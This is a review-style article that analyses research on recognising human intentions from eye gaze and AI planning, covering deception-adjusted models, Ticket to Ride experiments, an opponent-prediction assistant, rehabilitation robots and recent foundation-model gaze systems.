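The deception-adjusted model is meant to lower the scores of decoys and raise those of real goals that players avoid looking at. It is probably less effective against scattering, because many short looks at different places make no single target suspicious.

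### Discounting suspicious looks

The first correction is an "honesty degree" for each target, based on how long the player has looked at it:

honesty = 1 / (1 + e^(0.05 × (t − 350)))

Here t is the viewing time in milliseconds. Le and colleagues treat viewing much longer than the average fixation of about 300 milliseconds as a sign of deception. The honesty degree is 0.92 at 300 milliseconds, 0.5 at 350 and 0.007 at 450.

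The second correction moves credit from a suspicious target to the others:

credited time(i) = t(i) + v × (1 − honesty(a)) × t(a)

In this formula, a is the target the player looked at and i is another target that the player may secretly want. The model adjusts the number of looks in the same way. The factor v comes from a redefined "visual acuity" function:

v = e^(−(θ − 1.4)²)

where θ is the angle between the two targets as the player sees them, in radians. The 2020 model gave most credit to targets at the gaze point, but this function peaks 80 degrees away, at the edge of side vision. Le and colleagues reason that a deceiver's real goal is usually somewhere other than where they are looking.

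On a screen 60 centimetres away, the function v is 0.14 at the gaze point, 0.22 at 10 centimetres from it and 0.69 at 50 centimetres. It therefore gives higher values to the far side of the screen, which fits poorly with the players who hid their goal by looking just beside it.

Finally, the model multiplies each target's share of the credited gaze by its honesty degree and by the likelihood from planning. It leaves out the logarithm because Le and colleagues assume that deceivers find their real goal at the start and then hide it, so early looks are the most reliable.

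Suppose a player looks at a decoy for 450 milliseconds and at the real goal, 10 centimetres away, for 200. If we ignore the number of looks, the original gaze score is 54% for the decoy and 46% for the real goal. The new gaze score is 99% for the real goal. But an honest player who looks at the real goal for 450 milliseconds and at another place for 200 produces the same numbers, so the new score is 99% for the wrong place.

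The published formula makes this problem worse. Le and colleagues justify the honesty degree by the average length of a fixation but define t as the total time on a target. Two ordinary 300-millisecond looks would then reduce a target's honesty almost to zero. In a 21-minute board game, that would penalise nearly every route a player seriously considered. Their program may have used averages, which would fit their reasoning better.

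### A new navigation game

In the new game, 30 people steered a vehicle across a grid to one of several marked destinations. Each map had between three and six destinations. Everyone played three rounds of ten maps, which gave 900 games in total:

- In the first round, players simply went to the destination.
- In the second, they tried to hide the destination from an observer through their choice of path. They did not know that anyone would use their gaze to infer their intentions.
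- In the third, they knew about the use of gaze and tried to mislead with both their path and their eyes.

Le and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by the area under the precision-recall curve. A recogniser can count a goal as predicted when the probability it assigns to that goal exceeds a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more true goals but usually lets in more false ones, and the area summarises this trade-off over all cut-offs. A perfect recogniser scores 1, while random guessing among three to six destinations would score roughly 0.17 to 0.33.

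| Model | Natural moves and gaze | Deceptive moves, natural gaze | Deceptive moves and gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions-only | 0.829 | 0.319 | 0.427 |
| Gaze-only | 0.758 | 0.423 | 0.232 |
| Combined | 0.697 | 0.377 | 0.284 |
| Deception-adjusted | 0.753 | 0.336 | 0.425 |

Adding gaze made the planner less accurate in the first and third rounds. In the third, the combined model did little better than guessing, and the deception-adjusted model only matched the planner without gaze. Gaze helped in the second round, where people misled with their moves but not their eyes, and gaze alone did best in that round.

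The result for natural behaviour depends on the measure. Le and colleagues also calculated the average probability that each model assigned to the true destination over a game. By that measure, the combined model was slightly ahead in the first round, at 0.64 against 0.62, but clearly behind in the third, at 0.30 against 0.40.

They attribute gaze's poor performance to the simple map. The destination was a single red cell, which players could remember without looking at it again, so its gaze score stopped growing. Gaze was more useful in the first fifth of each game, when the models that used it gave the true destination a higher average probability than the actions-only model did in all three rounds.

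The deception-adjusted model also identified the right answer earlier than the actions-only model in the first two rounds. Le and colleagues claim the same for the third, but their test gives a p-value of 0.052, just above their threshold for significance. Everyone played the rounds in the same order, so practice and tiredness may explain some of the differences between rounds.

The best sign of deception in this game was how far players looked from the vehicle they were steering. They looked much farther from it when they tried to mislead with their eyes, an effect about three times as large as the changes in how long they looked at true and false destinations. Le and colleagues use this distance only to score how deceptive a player is, not to predict goals in the deception-adjusted model. A model that also used it to determine when gaze is reliable might do better, at least in games where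 players control a single moving object.

Le and colleagues also tried discounting suspicious moves, using a measure that Masters and Sardina designed for irrational behaviour. It lowers the recogniser's confidence when the moves suit none of the goals. The measure did not improve recognition in either game, according to Le and colleagues because it flattens the probabilities without raising that of the true goal.

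### Ticket to Ride again

The second test used the recordings of the 40 Ticket to Ride players. A prediction counted as correct if the player later claimed the predicted route.

| Model | Area, natural gaze | Area, deceptive gaze | Mean probability, natural gaze | Mean probability, deceptive gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions-only | 0.307 | 0.301 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Gaze-only | 0.396 | 0.307 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
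| Combined | 0.457 | 0.308 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Deception-adjusted | 0.740 | 0.949 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

*Combining gaze and AI planning for online human intention recognition* reports in its introduction that the combined model keeps its advantage whether gaze is natural or deceptive. In these results, the advantage measured by area almost disappears when gaze is deceptive, with 0.308 for the combined model, 0.307 for gaze alone and 0.301 for actions alone. The advantage remains when measured by mean probability, as the combined model gave the true routes 0.45 and the actions-only model gave them 0.12.

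The two papers are hard to compare exactly because they measure accuracy differently. Le and colleagues also describe their baseline as the 2018 model, and their formula for it contains no foveal vision function, so they may not have tested the version that the 2020 paper found robust. Still, their figures show that the model's robustness depends on how it is measured. The model kept much of its probability on routes the player wanted, but it was poor at distinguishing them from other routes.

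The paper does not adequately explain the deception-adjusted model's high scores. The model did much better than the combined model even with natural gaze, which had little deception to correct, and better still with deceptive gaze. The honesty degree may help for a reason unrelated to deception. The list of wrong answers included cards, tickets and the players' profiles as well as routes. Players have to look at their cards often, whatever route they want, so a penalty on long viewing would push these items down the list. Le and colleagues could check this by scoring the models on routes alone.

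The evidence on timing is also unclear. For Ticket to Ride, Singh and colleagues report identical significance test figures for how early each model was right and for mean probability, so one set is probably a copying error. Their text also gives two different answers on whether the deception-adjusted model was right earlier than the combined one.

The results from the two games suggest that gaze helps intention recognition most when people have to keep searching for what they want, as they do on the Ticket to Ride map.

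### An assistant that reports the opponent's plans

The Melbourne group had already used the 2018 model in 2019, in an assistant that told a Ticket to Ride player what the opponent was probably planning. The group hoped written predictions would be less distracting than a live heatmap of the opponent's gaze.

*Nonverbal Communication in Human-AI Interaction*, by Newn, Singh and colleagues, describes a study of how such an assistant should phrase its messages, in which 20 people played the assistant's part. Each watched a recorded game that they believed was live, with the opponent's gaze displayed, and sent predictions, with reasons, to a teammate who did not exist. They relied heavily on gaze in their explanations, so the researchers decided that the assistant should always mention it. A full message named the route the opponent seemed to be building, the parts already claimed, the places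 the opponent kept looking at and the likely next move.

The group then recruited 30 pairs of players for the main experiment. One player in each pair received help, and the other did not know that anyone was using their gaze in this way. The assisted player had a different kind of help in each of three games:

- a live heatmap of the opponent's gaze
- a detailed prediction with an explanation, every two minutes
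- a short prediction without an explanation, every minute

The program ranked the opponent's ten most likely plans, and a hidden researcher used fixed rules to turn them into sentences. So the experiment tested real predictions, but not a fully automatic assistant.

The researchers chose the program over a human adviser partly because it had done better on the recordings from *Looks can be deceiving*. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.57, compared with 0.37 for people watching the heatmap. This gives some support to the team's remark in The Conversation that the program is harder to fool than people, although the comparison doesn't separate deceptive players from natural ones.

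Despite the better predictions, the assistant had no effect on the players' results. The researchers also found no significant differences between the three kinds of help in preference, usefulness or perceived workload. However, they analysed the questionnaires with a test meant for separate groups, even though the same 30 people had tried all three kinds, so they may have missed real differences.

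In interviews, 10 of the 30 players called the heatmap distracting, but 16 found it informative. It received the highest ratings for both preference and usefulness. Ten players said they needed time to work out the written predictions, mostly because they didn't know where the cities were. Several preferred the short messages to the detailed ones.

Players also complained that the assistant could not tell them when the opponent was about to block them, because the planner left out blocking, and that it kept reporting plans that did not affect them. The predictions were most welcome early in the game, before the claimed routes made the opponent's plans obvious. The group concluded that an assistant should model both players, so that it could report only what its user needed to know, and should mark predictions on the map.

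### Predicting reaches in rehabilitation

Crocher and colleagues applied the gaze score from the board game, without the planner, to robots that help people relearn arm movements after a neurological injury. Without an estimate of where the patient wants to reach, such a robot can give only general support. The arm's initial direction may be a poor guide to the target because the injury can disrupt the movement. Their method therefore uses gaze to estimate where the person wants to reach, and uses the start of the movement only to detect when they want to move.

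Six healthy volunteers sat at a touch screen with one wrist strapped to a robot arm, which recorded the movement without assisting it. Each made 40 reaches, each towards one of three targets. The program scored the targets using the person's gaze in the 400 milliseconds before the hand reached a low speed. It picked the right target 73% of the time when people had to find a particular animal among three, and 60% of the time when they could choose freely among three identical targets. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time.

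Crocher and colleagues consider this too inaccurate for treatment. They suspect that people in the free-choice task reached by reflex, without comparing the targets. This is consistent with Le and colleagues' finding with the simple map that gaze is less informative when there is nothing to search for. Most of the errors involved the middle target. Crocher's group has not yet shown how the method works with patients, who may concentrate harder on the task but may also have noisier gaze.

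### Who cites the paper

An October 2025 copy of the publisher's page lists 33 works that cite the 2020 paper. Two clearly build on its model. Le and colleagues extend it, and Crocher and colleagues reuse its gaze score. Singh co-authored both, so neither is evidence that an outside group has adopted the method. The assistant came out before the 2020 paper and builds on the 2018 version.

Other citations come from a wider range of subjects. *STABC-IR* (2023), on recognising the intentions of aircraft, lists human behaviour prediction among the fields that use intention recognition, but its own method is a neural network. The publisher's list also includes a survey of how robots moving among people avoid conflicts with them, and an article on logic and collaboration.

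Two 2024 papers on gaze also cite the 2020 paper. *Gaze-Based Intention Recognition for Human-Robot Collaboration* is also about recognizing intentions from gaze. *A Transformer-Based Model for the Prediction of Human Gaze Behavior on Videos* is about the opposite problem, predicting where people will look.

In their summary of the assistant project, Newn and colleagues said that perhaps their most prominent challenge was making such models work in other settings. Somebody has to describe the possible intentions, target areas and actions again for each new setting.

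### Gaze-based systems in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems avoid much of this preparation by using foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad collections of text or images. These systems use general knowledge of what people do with the objects they look at, instead of calculating which goal best fits a person's past actions.

*MindEye-OmniAssist* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotic helper for people with limited use of their arms. One program identifies the objects in view, and a second, trained on about two hours of recordings from eight volunteers, predicts which of them the user wants to use. The system then passes the names of those objects to DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to suggest what the person may want to do, such as making coffee if the objects are coffee, a cup and a kettle. A voice prompt asks the user to confirm the guess, and the user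 looks down to agree or up to refuse.

In 55 trials, the system recognised the user's intention 52 times and completed the task 41 times, so most failures came after recognition.

*Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMMA, a system that uses no task-specific training. It takes gaze from a pair of smart glasses and marks where the user looked with numbered dots on a picture from the robot's camera. A vision-language model, which can process both images and text, then works out what the user wants. Users may look at objects in a different order from the one in which the robot must act. For example, someone who looks at a glass of milk and then at a microwave wants the robot to open the microwave first.

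Of the five models the researchers compared, Google's Gemini Pro did best, identifying the intention correctly in 94% of 30 tabletop scenes they had designed. It was correct in 73% of 45 more varied scenes from an existing robot dataset, where it had to choose among ten instructions. Developers have since released stronger models, so the method can probably do better now.

GAMMA took less than half as much of the user's time as an eye-operated control panel. Participants still preferred the panel because it gave them more control over the robot. As with the Ticket to Ride assistant, accurate inference was not enough to make people prefer the system.

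Both systems solve an easier problem than Singh and colleagues did, in one important respect. Researchers distinguish "keyhole" recognition, where people act without regard to the observer, from cases where people try to reveal or hide their goal. GAMMA's users were trying to reveal theirs. A look counted only if it lasted two seconds, ten times the threshold in the 2020 model, so users were in effect giving instructions. Ticket to Ride players were not using their gaze to communicate, and half of them had reason to disguise it.

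The newer systems also infer a task from the objects a person has just looked at, without weighing a history of actions. A system can use general knowledge to link a kettle to coffee, but not to work out which two cities are on a player's secret ticket. It would need to combine the player's gaze with the routes already claimed, as the 2020 model does. A language model might be able to do this if given both, but neither experiment tested this.

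In *Gaze-to-text Generation*, Mondal, Samaras and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe a person's goal in free-form text, whereas the 2020 model by Singh and colleagues can recognise only the intentions its designers included. To help their model separate the signs of a goal from personal viewing habits, Mondal and colleagues have a language model write explanations of why someone with that goal would look where the person did.

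*GazeVLA* (2026) controls a robot using predicted gaze instead of tracking a user's eyes during the task. Its model takes an instruction and a camera image, predicts where a person would look, and uses that prediction as a stand-in for intention when choosing the robot's movements.
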